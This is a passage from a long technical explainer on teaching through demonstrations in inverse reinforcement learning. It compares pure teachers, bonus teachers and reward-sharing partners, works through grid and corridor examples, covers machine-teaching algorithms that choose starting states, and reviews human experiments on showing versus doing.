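| Cell 8 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
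| Cell 9 | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| Cell 10 | 12.8 | 16 | 3.2 |

The gains add up to 8.4 over all eleven cells, an average of about 0.76 per deployment. Nine deployments yield 6.9, which is less than the reward lost on the detour, and ten yield 7.6, so the detour is worthwhile only with ten or more deployments. With only one deployment, as in the gridworld experiment, a demonstrator in this corridor would do better to be greedy.

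The result depends heavily on where the learner starts. If it always started in cell 8, 9 or 10, the average gain would be 2.73, and by the third deployment the total gain would exceed the reward the teacher gave up by taking the detour. If it always started in the left half, the detour would never make up for that lost reward.

The detour isn't worthwhile if the deployment is too long. Stopping at cell 9 saves the learner the walk to cell 1, but that walk matters less the more steps the learner has. With 36 steps or more, the learner does best by walking to cell 1 from anywhere, so it gains nothing from knowing about cell 9. The detour is therefore worthwhile for ten deployments of 20 steps but not for a single deployment of 200 steps. It also isn't worthwhile if the second reward is too small. If the reward at cell 9 were 0.6 instead of 0.8, a learner with 20 steps would have no reason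 to stop there, wherever it started.

In the gridworld experiment, teaching reduced the learner's average regret by 11.1 with three features and by 11.8 with ten, so it increased the total reward of demonstrator and learner only if the demonstrator gave up less reward than that on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report how much it gave up. A detour probably lost less reward than in the corridor, because the hills on their map are broad and a demonstrator still gets some reward on the slopes, but a random map can also have pits between the hills.

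### How close the rule comes to a best response

The theory behind the experiment is that a demonstrator who shares the learner's later reward will teach without being told to. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the demonstrator's rule contains an explicit teaching term. The researchers chose that term's weight, η, by cross-validation before the game began, trying different values and keeping one that worked well, rather than deriving it from the length of the deployment phase or the reward at stake there. The experiment therefore shows that a demonstrator with a suitable teaching term can greatly help a literal learner, but not that shared reward alone would have led the demonstrator to make the same detour.

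The teaching term is also only a proxy for the learner's regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that regret would be the correct penalty but takes a lot of computation, so they used the distance between feature counts instead. Hadfield-Menell describes the method as a heuristic in the later thesis.

The two can conflict, even in the three-square row. Suppose the learner starts its deployment on the right square with six steps and acts on the most probable weights. After the greedy demonstration it thinks the right square is terrible, so it walks to the left square and earns 5. After the pedagogical demonstration it thinks the right square is worth 0.97, so it stays there and earns only 4.8. From the other two squares, it does equally well after either demonstration. The demonstrator has given up 1.4 to give the learner a more accurate map, yet the learner earns slightly less. Such cases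 can't have dominated the experiment, since regret fell sharply on average, but they show why a demonstrator that computed regret exactly would sometimes skip a detour that the rule selects.

Even an exact best response would be best only for this particular learner. If the players in the corridor could agree on a code beforehand, the demonstrator wouldn't need to walk to cell 9. It could wait one step before setting off for cell 1, which both would understand to mean that cell 9 is worth 0.8. The demonstrator would give up 1 unit of reward instead of 7.2, and the learner's gains would make up for that loss by the second deployment. A learner running maximum-entropy IRL would treat the pause as a meaningless mistake.

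Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games that need no such prior agreement. They start with a literal learner, let the demonstrator respond to it, and then let the learner respond to that demonstrator. They prove that this single round reaches an optimal joint policy if the demonstrator ends up with a distinct action for every possible goal and loses no reward by taking any of them. The corridor fails this condition because only the greedy path earns 17, and the demonstrator has to leave that path to signal anything about cell 9.

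### Later versions of the experiment

The demonstrators in the gridworld experiment were all simulated. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that a standard IRL algorithm also learns better from people who are trying to show a task than from people simply doing it. In *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse rebuilt the greedy demonstrator, the feature-matching rule and the maximum-entropy learner for a course at the École Polytechnique. Their project is a useful check on the method, but it does not replace a replication on larger tasks.

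Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues extended the teaching side in *Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their teacher gives the learner a sequence of demonstrations instead of a single path, and picks each one according to how well the learner is currently doing. They proved that the learner converges, and the teacher greatly sped up its progress in a car-driving simulator. Unlike the 2016 rule, which fixes a target in advance, this teacher can correct a misunderstanding.

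The teacher in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* orders its demonstrations by how difficult they are for the teacher and for the learner. It doesn't need to know the details of the learner's algorithm, whereas a teacher using the 2016 rule has to predict the average feature counts that the learner expects. Both later methods rate a demonstration by how much it speeds up learning, without weighing that benefit against the reward that a demonstrator like the one in the corridor would lose by giving it.

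## Teaching as the aim, as a weighted term, and as a result of shared reward

The feature-matching rule contains a term for teaching, but the demonstrator in the office-supplies game teaches without one. Words like "pedagogical" can obscure this difference because researchers use them for demonstrators with quite different motives. A *pure teacher* aims only to be understood. A *bonus teacher* collects task reward and earns a bonus whenever the learner's belief improves. A *partner* seeks only reward, including what the learner earns later. All three may take the same path in a simple task, but in other tasks they teach different things and stop teaching at different times.

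### Being understood as the only aim

The pure teacher comes from research on how people teach concepts by example, often called Bayesian teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, observed that most models of learning treat examples as random draws, whereas a teacher picks the examples that best steer the learner away from wrong answers. *Showing versus Doing* gives the example of someone teaching what an even number is. Random sampling would produce three 2s just as often as it would produce 2, 18 and 202, but a learner who saw only 2s would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

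In the model of Shafto and colleagues, the learner knows that the teacher is trying to help, so the best example depends on how the learner will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how the teacher chooses. *Showing versus Doing* breaks this circle by having the teacher address a literal learner. If R is the true reward function, the teacher picks a path with probability

P(path | R) = P(R | path)^α / Σ P(R | path′)^α,

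where P(R | path) is the learner's belief in R after watching the path, and the sum runs over all the paths the teacher considers. The exponent α is now the strength of the teacher's preference for clear paths, not the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows it picks the clearest path nearly every time. The reward along the path doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only because a literal learner expects to see rewarding paths.

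### Why one of two equally short paths is clearer

An appendix to *Showing versus Doing* proves that a pure teacher can prefer one of two equally short paths to the goal. The proof uses a grid three squares wide and two high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, with possible goals X in the top left corner and Y in the top right. Entering either corner ends the episode. The two shortest paths to X are an outer path (left, then up) and an inner path (up, then left).

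Suppose a noisily rational demonstrator with two equally good first steps takes each with probability 0.45 and the bad one with probability 0.10. On its second step, it moves toward its goal with probability 0.90. If it is in the top middle square, it takes each of two wrong steps with probability 0.05. The learner initially considers X and Y equally likely.

| Path | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Belief in X afterwards |
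|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.976 |
| Inner | 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 | 0.947 |

A demonstrator heading for X takes the two paths equally often. One heading for Y would have to make two mistakes to take the outer path but only one to take the inner path, because stepping up is a sensible way to begin a walk to Y. The outer path is therefore stronger evidence for X.

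The general proof takes a few lines. Let a and b be the probabilities of the outer and inner paths when the goal is X, and let d and c be the probabilities of the same two paths when the goal is Y. The argument needs only a ≥ b and c > d. It follows that ac > bd. Adding ab to both sides gives a(b + c) > b(a + d), and therefore

a / (a + d) > b / (b + c).

The left side is the learner's belief in X after the outer path, and the right side is its belief after the inner path, so a pure teacher favours the outer path whenever α is above zero.

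The preference can be very weak. With the numbers in the table and α = 1, the teacher takes the outer path 48.8 percent of the time and the inner path 47.4 percent, and otherwise walks to the wrong goal. At α = 20, it still takes the inner path 36 percent of the time.

### Being understood early

The learner's beliefs on the two paths differ much more before the paths end. After a step to the left, the learner's belief in X is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82, while after a step up it is still 0.5. The outer path is therefore far better for a demonstrator that needs to be understood quickly, such as a robot clearing a table with a person who has to know which object it is reaching for.

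Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, planned movements for this purpose. The robot is now the one that knows the goal, and a person is the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the theory in full. They call a motion *legible* if an observer can infer the goal from it quickly and confidently, and *predictable* if it is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Their score for legibility is

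∫ P(G | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where G is the true goal and f(t) is a weight that is larger early on, such as the time remaining. A rough version for the small grid gives the belief after the first step a weight of 2 and the belief after the second step a weight of 1. The outer path then scores 0.87 and the inner path 0.65.

When Dragan and Srinivasa optimised this score for a reaching movement, the path bent away from the object the robot was not reaching for, although they had not programmed a rule for exaggeration. But the score does not include the cost of the motion, and they proved that with two goals the optimisation can keep bending the path further without limit. They therefore capped the cost of the motion.

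To test the limit, they showed 297 people a video of a simulated robot following one of seven paths and asked them to stop it when they knew the robot's goal. Legibility rose as the limit was relaxed to 40, but did not improve further at 320. In a follow-up, 90 people who saw only the first half of a path were less confident about the goal at 320 than at 40, and more inclined to think that the robot was going for neither object. In the model, observers compare only the two listed goals, but real observers can also decide that the robot is malfunctioning.

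Legible motion is thus pure teaching with an emphasis on early understanding and a limit on the path's cost. Below the limit, cost does not affect which path the planner chooses. Once the path reaches the limit, the planner in effect subtracts a weighted cost from the legibility score, so it resembles a bonus teacher.

### A bonus on top of the task reward

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, model a person who cares about both the task and the lesson. At each step this demonstrator receives

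r′ = r + κ · (b_after(R) − b_before(R)),

where r is the ordinary reward and b(R) is a literal learner's belief in the true reward function, before and after the step. The weight κ sets the importance of teaching, and κ = 0 gives a greedy demonstrator.

Ho, Littman and colleagues had already switched to a model of this general kind in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. They reported that it captured aspects of their data that the formula for choosing whole paths had missed. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) use the same bonus in *Communication in Action*, and give the example of a father who ties his daughter's shoes while showing her how, because he wants both to get them tied and for her to learn.

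A bonus teacher has to plan over the learner's belief as well as its own position, because the same step earns a large bonus if the learner is unsure and almost none if the learner is already convinced. A belief can take infinitely many values, so Ho and colleagues planned over a finite sample of beliefs that the learner was likely to reach.

If later rewards count as much as early ones, the bonuses over a whole path add up to κ times the difference between the learner's final and initial beliefs. The teacher therefore earns no more by raising a belief, lowering it and raising it again than by raising it once. The teacher will also never give up more than κ in task reward, because a belief cannot rise by more than 1. With discounting, the teacher can earn a small bonus even when the belief ends where it started. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95, a rise of 0.2 now and a fall of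 0.2 ten steps later give a net bonus of 0.08κ.

Nothing in the task determines κ. Ho and colleagues set it to 10 in simulations where reaching the goal was also worth 10.

A partner doesn't need such a weight. It gives up reward only if the learner will earn more than that amount as a result, which is the rule from the office-supplies game. Milli and Dragan point out that a pure teacher and a partner can play the same game with different payoffs. In the partner's version, both players receive the reward that the learner earns when it acts. In the pure teacher's version, both receive a score for the accuracy of the learner's estimate.

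### All three on one grid

The same six squares can be rearranged to tell the three demonstrators apart. The two top corners are now blocked, and the goal is between them, directly above the start. An orange tile is to the left of the start and a purple tile is to the right. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.5. Each colour is either safe or dangerous, and a dangerous tile subtracts 2 every time an agent steps on it. Both colours are in fact safe, but the learner starts out considering all four combinations equally likely. It expects a noisily rational demonstrator and sets its confidence in the demonstrator's skill to 1.

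A greedy demonstrator steps up to the goal and earns a reward of 9.5. Visiting a coloured tile and returning takes two extra steps and reduces the reward by 1. The return step gives the learner no information, because there is no other way off the tile.

| Visits to orange, purple | Demonstrator's reward | Belief that both are safe | Belief that orange is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 9.5 | 0.199 | 0.442 |
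| 1, 0 | 8.5 | 0.329 | 0.822 |
| 2, 0 | 7.5 | 0.340 | 0.964 |
| 1, 1 | 7.5 | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| 2, 2 | 5.5 | 0.906 | 0.951 |
| 3, 3 | 3.5 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

A pure teacher with a large α goes back and forth for as long as it can, since each pair of visits makes the learner a little more certain. *Showing versus Doing* predicts such loops when the penalty per step is small and the demonstrator can return to an informative step without suggesting anything false on the way. Its algorithm considers only paths that a greedy demonstrator might plausibly take and that are below a maximum length. Without some such restriction, infinitely many paths would leave the learner almost certain, and the sum in the formula would be infinite. With a limit of 13 steps, the teacher visits each tile three times.

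A bonus teacher with κ = 10 visits each tile twice. Its reward plus ten times the final belief is 14.6, compared with 13.9 for one visit to each tile, 13.3 for three and 11.5 for none. It stops at two because a third visit to each tile would lower the reward by 2 and raise the bonus by only 0.7. The teacher goes straight to the goal if κ is below about 4.6, and visits each tile once if κ is between 4.6 and 7.5.

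The partner's behavior depends on the learner's next task. Suppose the learner will cross another board three times. The short route leads over one orange tile, the alternative takes two extra steps, and there is no purple tile. The detour reduces reward by 1 and a dangerous tile reduces it by 2, so the learner takes the short route if it thinks orange is more likely safe than not. After a greedy demonstration, it assigns a probability of 0.442 to orange being safe, so it takes the detour all three times and loses 3. A single visit to orange by the partner loses 1 but raises this probability to 0.822, which prevents the loss of 3. The partner then goes to the goal, because a second visit would lose another 1 without changing what the learner does, and a visit to purple would be useless.

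Changing the learner's board changes the partner's path but not the others'.

| The learner's choice | Pure teacher | Bonus teacher (κ = 10) | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orange tile or two extra steps | 3 orange, 3 purple | 2 orange, 2 purple | 1 orange |
| Three orange tiles or two extra steps | 3 orange, 3 purple | 2 orange, 2 purple | 2 orange |
| One orange tile or four extra steps | 3 orange, 3 purple | 2 orange, 2 purple | none |

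With three orange tiles on the short route, the learner could lose 6, so its belief that orange is safe must exceed 0.833 before it will cross. One visit by the partner leaves that belief just short of the threshold, so the partner goes back for a second. Looping is therefore not a sure sign of a pure teacher. In the last row, the detour reduces reward as much as a dangerous tile does, so the learner takes the short route anyway and the partner has nothing to teach.

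On this grid, no value of κ makes a bonus teacher visit orange once without visiting purple, because its bonus depends on the learner's belief in the whole reward function. A designer could base the bonus only on beliefs about orange, but would then have to know in advance which facts matter, whereas a partner works this out from the reward.

The partner can do so only if it knows what the learner will face. If a purple tile appeared unexpectedly on the second board, a learner taught by the partner would avoid it, because the learner would assign a probability of only 0.396 to purple being safe. The pure teacher's extra visits are useful only if the teacher doesn't know the learner's tasks.

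### Built-in and emergent teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their model and earlier work on optimal teaching. Efficient learning is the objective in the earlier work, but they write that it emerges as a property of optimal play in an assistance game.

Much of the evidence for informative demonstrations cannot show that teaching results from shared reward, because the demonstrators had a teaching objective from the start. This is true of the path formula in *Showing versus Doing*, the weighted bonus, and the feature-matching rule behind the gridworld detour. Such models can still produce behavior that nobody specified, such as the exaggerated curve in legible motion, but that motion was scored only on how well observers could understand it.

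The office-supplies theorem answers the objection because its payoff counts only paperclips and staples. Malik and colleagues' exact solutions of small cooking games answer it too. In both cases, the motive to teach emerges from the shared reward, but the planner is built with an accurate model of how the learner will interpret each action.

A teaching term may also be just an approximation of the learner's regret, as in the feature-matching rule. A demonstrator can therefore aim to maximize shared reward and still plan with a weighted teaching term.

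The same ambiguity affects models of people. Ho and colleagues promised their demonstrators the points that a partner would later win, which is a shared reward, and then described the resulting paths using a model with a bonus for belief. A good fit is evidence that people plan for what the observer will infer. To test whether they value the observer's understanding for itself, researchers would also have to vary which facts the observer will need and check whether people still visit the purple tile when that tile no longer matters.

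## Informing the learner by choosing where to start

The gridworld demonstrators so far started from a fixed square, so they could inform the learner only through their path. A teacher that can also choose the starting square may be able to teach the same thing while acting optimally throughout.

In the eleven-cell corridor, where cell 1 gives 1 per step and cell 9 gives 0.8, a demonstrator with a single run from cell 5 had to give up 7.2 to show the learner both rewards. Suppose instead that it has two runs of 20 steps and chooses where each one begins. From cell 6, it does best by going to cell 1, which earns 16, compared with 14.4 for cell 9. From cell 7, it does best by going to cell 9, which earns 15.2, compared with 15 for cell 1. Let x be the reward per step in cell 9. A learner that expects optimal behaviour infers from the first run that 18x is at most 16, and from the second that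 19x is at least 15, so x lies between 0.789 and 0.889. Every value in that range leads the learner to the best cell from every starting point, so its regret over 20 steps is zero.

### Starting near a tipping point

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, developed an algorithm that finds such starts. The teacher always follows its optimal policy. When it takes action a in state s, the learner can conclude that a is at least as good as any alternative b. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is a linear inequality on the weights:

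θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, a) stands for the discounted feature counts that the teacher expects if it takes a and then follows its policy. To measure the learner's remaining uncertainty, the algorithm draws random weights from a bounded range and calculates the share that satisfies every inequality so far. It then works as follows:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights.
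2. For each possible start, calculate the share of weights that would remain after a demonstration from there.
3. Give the demonstration that leaves the smallest share.
4. Repeat until the share falls below a threshold.

Picking demonstrations one at a time rules out at least 63 percent as much as the best set of the same size, though it is not always optimal. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a demonstration never rules out more weights later in the sequence than it would have earlier.

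Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on four navigation tasks. It tended to start demonstrations where two routes are almost equally good. In one task, dark ground carries a larger penalty than light ground, and the algorithm chose a square from which a long light route is only just better than a short dark one. A single demonstration from there shows how much worse the dark ground is. In another task, two goals are equally valuable, and one demonstration is not enough because the learner could conclude that the teacher was avoiding the other goal.

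With random starts, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well in the two tasks with different kinds of ground, and about 8 times as many in the two with two goals. The random demonstrations were also optimal from where they began, so the whole difference came from the choice of start.

### Which starts people choose

Cakmak and Lopes then asked 80 people to teach one of the four tasks to a simulated robot. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal path from it, so participants chose only the start. Half were asked to choose informative paths. The other half were also advised, based on the algorithm, to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternatives are also good options. Uncertainty in the table is the share of possible weights that remained after the lesson.

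| Task | Optimal teachers, no guidance | Optimal teachers, guidance | Uncertainty, no guidance | Uncertainty, guidance | Uncertainty, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grounds cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark ground costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two equal goals | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One goal worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

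Guidance raised the number of optimal teachers from 5 to 17 out of 40, a difference that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time. Within individual tasks, the fall in uncertainty was statistically significant only for the one with a penalty for dark ground. (The paper's text says the significant result was for the task with two equal goals, but its table gives p = 0.07 for that task.) Even with guidance, most people were far from optimal. Some assumed the longest path was the most informative, and others started too close to the goal.

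The study shows that people often miss the best starting points. It could not test whether they would give up reward to teach, because the program allowed only optimal paths.

### Covering every inequality

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two problems with measuring uncertainty by the share of remaining weights. First, a threshold that suits one task may be too strict or too loose for another. Second, if the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two resulting inequalities together force an equality. Almost no random weights satisfy it, so the measured uncertainty drops to zero and the algorithm stops, even if very different reward functions still fit.

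Their solution was to work out in advance which inequalities the learner needs. One of their examples is a grid two squares high and three wide. The goal is in the top left corner, the top middle square is grey, and all the others, including the goal, are white. The discount factor is 0.9. From the top right corner, the teacher goes down and around the grey square instead of straight through it. Three inequalities describe the weights that make its policy optimal:

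1. θ_white ≤ 0. Otherwise the teacher would delay reaching the goal to collect more reward.
2. θ_grey ≤ θ_white. Otherwise it would go through grey from the bottom middle square.
3. θ_grey ≤ 2.539 · θ_white. Otherwise it would go through grey from the top right corner.

The third comes from comparing the two routes from the top right corner. The route around grey is at least as good if

θ_white · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≥ θ_white + 0.9 · θ_grey + 0.9² · θ_white,

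which simplifies to (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) · θ_white ≥ θ_grey. Since θ_white is not positive, the third inequality implies the second, so the teacher can drop the second from its list.

| Start | Inequalities the demonstration implies | Share of weights between −1 and 1 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 1 | 50% |
| Bottom middle or bottom right | 1 and 2 | 12.5% |
| Top right | 1, 2 and 3 | 4.9% |

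One demonstration from the top right corner therefore teaches everything the learner needs on this grid. After a demonstration from the bottom right, however, the learner might settle on weights of −1 for white and −2 for grey. If the true weights were −1 and −4, the learner would walk through grey from the top right corner and lose 1.31. The table also shows the problem with thresholds. An algorithm set to continue until 1 percent of the weights remained would never reach its target, because 4.9 percent fit the teacher's whole policy.

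On larger grids, one demonstration may not be enough to imply every inequality. Finding the fewest demonstrations that together imply them all is a set cover problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list. Brown and Niekum's algorithm lists the inequalities, removes the redundant ones, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that implies the most inequalities not yet covered. They compared it with the earlier method on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, using single-action demonstrations.

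| Method | Actions demonstrated | Learner's regret | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining share, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Remaining share, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |

The earlier method used fewer demonstrations only because it stopped too soon. Set cover almost eliminated regret without identifying the true weights. This is because any weights that satisfy all the inequalities lead to the right behaviour on that grid, unless they make every square equally rewarding.

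The number of demonstrations the algorithm needs to cover all the inequalities can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities. Brown and Niekum say that the algorithm comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the minimum, but that factor describes how many inequalities a fixed number of demonstrations can cover.

### A learner that sees different features

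Both methods assume that the learner can see every feature that affects the reward. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) showed that when the learner cannot, an optimal demonstration can be a worse lesson than a suboptimal one. In the paper's example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and an agent must move left or right at every step. The learner can see only whether an agent is in the middle cell, and it tries to match how often the teacher is there.

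An optimal teacher goes right and alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. An agent that goes left and alternates between the first two cells is in the middle just as often, so the learner may choose that policy and earn −0.75 per step. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, it earns only 0.25 per step, but the learner's worst matching policy earns −0.25.

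This favours the suboptimal lesson only if the teacher wants to guard against the worst case. The rewards are symmetrical, so a learner that picked between the two matching policies at random would earn zero on average after either lesson. A teacher that maximised expected shared reward would have no reason to give up any reward.

Haug and colleagues call the size of the problem the *teaching risk*. With the true weights scaled to length 1, it is

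ρ = max θ · v,

where v ranges over the directions of length at most 1 that the learner cannot see. If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts as far as it can see them, the difference in their rewards is at most ρ times the distance between their true feature counts. In the five-cell example ρ is 1, the highest possible value.

The teacher can reduce the risk by adding a feature, such as by telling a person what to look for or installing a sensor on a robot. In the example, a sensor for the rightmost cell would solve the problem, because only the optimal policy would then match what the learner sees. Yet ρ would fall only to 0.77, so the bound can greatly overstate the risk, as Haug and colleagues also found in larger grids. Their algorithm, which adds the feature that reduces ρ the most, clearly beat adding features at random. It did almost as well as a much slower method that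 simulates the learner's performance with every candidate feature.

### Adapting to the learner's progress

*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) presents two teachers that choose where each demonstration starts based on the learner's progress, then demonstrate optimally from there. One has access to the learner's current weights and update rule, and picks the demonstration that brings those weights closest to a target. If the available demonstrations are rich enough and the learner can represent a good policy, the number of demonstrations this teacher needs grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

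The other teacher knows neither the weights nor the update rule. It tests the learner after every five demonstrations and then starts where the learner's reward differs most from its own. In a driving simulator where the learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, the teacher mostly chose roads with grass, pedestrians or carpool lanes, which the learner still had to learn about.

The second teacher failed when the learner could not represent the reward. Driving in the carpool lane was good unless police were present, and the learner's linear reward function could not express this combination. The teacher kept demonstrating the same kind of road without making progress, and the learner did worse overall than after random demonstrations. A learner with a more flexible reward function did not have this problem.

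The learner can also choose where demonstrations start. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can get stuck if it follows an earlier rule and requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a "jail" square that nobody can leave, every action is equally good, so the expert acts at random and the learner keeps asking about the jail. Under the paper's own rule, the learner requests the demonstration that should reveal most about where its policy loses reward. This rule has a guarantee that holds even if the expert makes mistakes, provided the learner knows how noisy the expert is.

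A learner that asks questions has to guess which starting states will be informative, while a teacher can work this out because it knows the reward. Still, in Brown and Niekum's tests on 100 random grids, the best rule for choosing questions did nearly as well as their set-cover teacher.

### When the trade-off remains

A teacher who can freely choose where demonstrations start does not have to give up reward to be informative, provided that the teacher can give enough demonstrations, the learner sees the relevant features, and the learner will later act in the same environment. The teacher must also lose nothing by choosing the starts, as in a simulator or a practice session.

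If the reward during the demonstrations counts, a teacher can lose some of it by choosing an informative start. In the corridor, the runs from cells 6 and 7 earn 31.2 in total, while two greedy runs from cell 5 earn 34. The teacher therefore loses 2.8 by choosing the informative starts, even though every step in those runs is optimal. This is still much less than it would lose by taking the detour. Brown and Niekum count only the number of demonstrations, but they note that a teacher could penalize expensive or dangerous demonstrations more heavily.

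With one run, the corridor teacher can show that x is below 0.889 or above 0.789, but not both. If the start is fixed, it has to leave the best path to show more, unless several paths are equally good. The same limit applies when someone does the task for real, because they can't choose where to start. A surgeon can pick an instructive case on a simulator, but in a real operation has to treat the condition the patient has.

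Even unlimited optimal demonstrations from every start may not be enough if the learner will later act in a different environment. On the six-square grid, they cannot show whether grey is three or thirty times as bad as white. The difference would matter on a larger map where going around a grey square took twenty steps. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that this kind of ambiguity can remain in a single environment however much feedback the teacher gives. They extended set cover so that the teacher first chooses the environments and then the feedback within them. A learner taught this way had zero regret on small grids it had never seen, while one taught with randomly spread feedback had substantial regret.

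Larian and colleagues also tested demonstrations against direct comparisons, in which the teacher says which of two paths is better. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function the most with five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did better when feedback was unlimited, because an optimal demonstration never shows which of two inferior paths is worse.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment in which the expert demonstrates. It first tries each available environment, then asks for demonstrations where it has the most left to learn. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn a reward function that worked equally well across environments.

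## How people demonstrate when they know they are teaching

People act differently when they know that someone will learn from watching them. The clearest evidence comes from the two experiments in *Showing versus Doing*, which first appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2016, and from later experiments by the same group. It is much less clear whether people will also give up reward to teach, because most of these experiments let them teach without losing any.

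### Three goals on a grid

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 60 people online and excluded one because of missing data. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. At first they found the reward by trial and error, and after that the researchers told them where it was. People in the Do group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. People in the Show group had to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did.

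One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right. Going up first rules out the lower goal, so it is the clearer route to the upper one. The researchers counted these clearer routes for two of the goals, with three trials for each. On average, the Show group took the clearer route 1.82 times out of three, and the Do group took it 1.05 times. Chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

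For the lower right goal, the researchers' model predicted no difference between the groups. But the Show group changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the Do group (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that people swerved to signal that they were now heading straight for the goal.

Reaching a goal shows what it is, so a partner who watched to the end hardly needed the extra clarity. People provided it anyway, but doing so could not reduce their bonus, which depended only on the partner.

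### Safe and dangerous tiles

In the second experiment, demonstrators could lose points of their own, each worth two cents. Each round ended at a yellow goal tile, which brought 10 points in total, and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). This made eight possible reward functions, and every participant practised with all of them before demonstrating each one.

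The Do group played and kept their points. The Show group also kept their points, but knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid. They also knew that the partner's points would be added to their bonus. Because the grid changed, the partner could not simply copy the most rewarding path.

The researchers recruited 60 people and analysed 58, 29 in each group. In the table, entropy measures the variety of tile colours a person visited. It is zero if all the visits are to one colour and rises as the visits spread more evenly across colours.

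| Measure | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of visits to coloured tiles | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to squares already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the Do group took efficient routes to the goal. People in the Show group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). A few participants took more than 25 steps.

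The Show group's long and varied paths were not random wandering. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues fitted two models to each person's behaviour in the same data. One was a noisily rational greedy demonstrator, and the other was a bonus teacher, which has three more parameters and includes the greedy demonstrator as a special case. The extra parameters significantly improved the fit for the Show group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for the Do group (p = 0.15). If the Show group had been wandering at random, the greedy model could have accounted for their paths with a higher level of noise.

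The detours also helped an algorithm that was not designed to learn from teaching. *Showing versus Doing* reports that a maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm, which assumes a noisily rational greedy demonstrator, generally came closer to the true reward function when it learned from the Show group. The researchers made the algorithm's task easier by ruling out rewards above zero for any colour, and they give no significance test for the comparison. Still, the result matches the gridworld simulations, where a literal learner also did better after a pedagogical demonstration.

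### Why the detours cost no points

The two groups earned the same reward, as far as the experiment could tell (p = 0.80). (The paper reports a t statistic of 0.026, which would give p = 0.98. A value of 0.26 would match the reported p, so a digit has probably slipped. The conclusion is the same either way.)

The rules of the game explain this result, because they allowed a demonstrator to teach well and still get a perfect score. People didn't lose any points for stepping on white or safe tiles, so someone could cross the board ten times and still finish with 10 points. They lost points only for stepping on a dangerous tile, which would also have misled a literal learner into thinking the tile was safe.

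Participants lost no points by taking detours, so any later gain was enough to justify teaching. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish someone who would give up half their points to teach a partner from someone who would not give up a single point. The detours did take time, which matters to people doing paid tasks online, but the researchers measured reward only in points.

### Paying to show that a jump works

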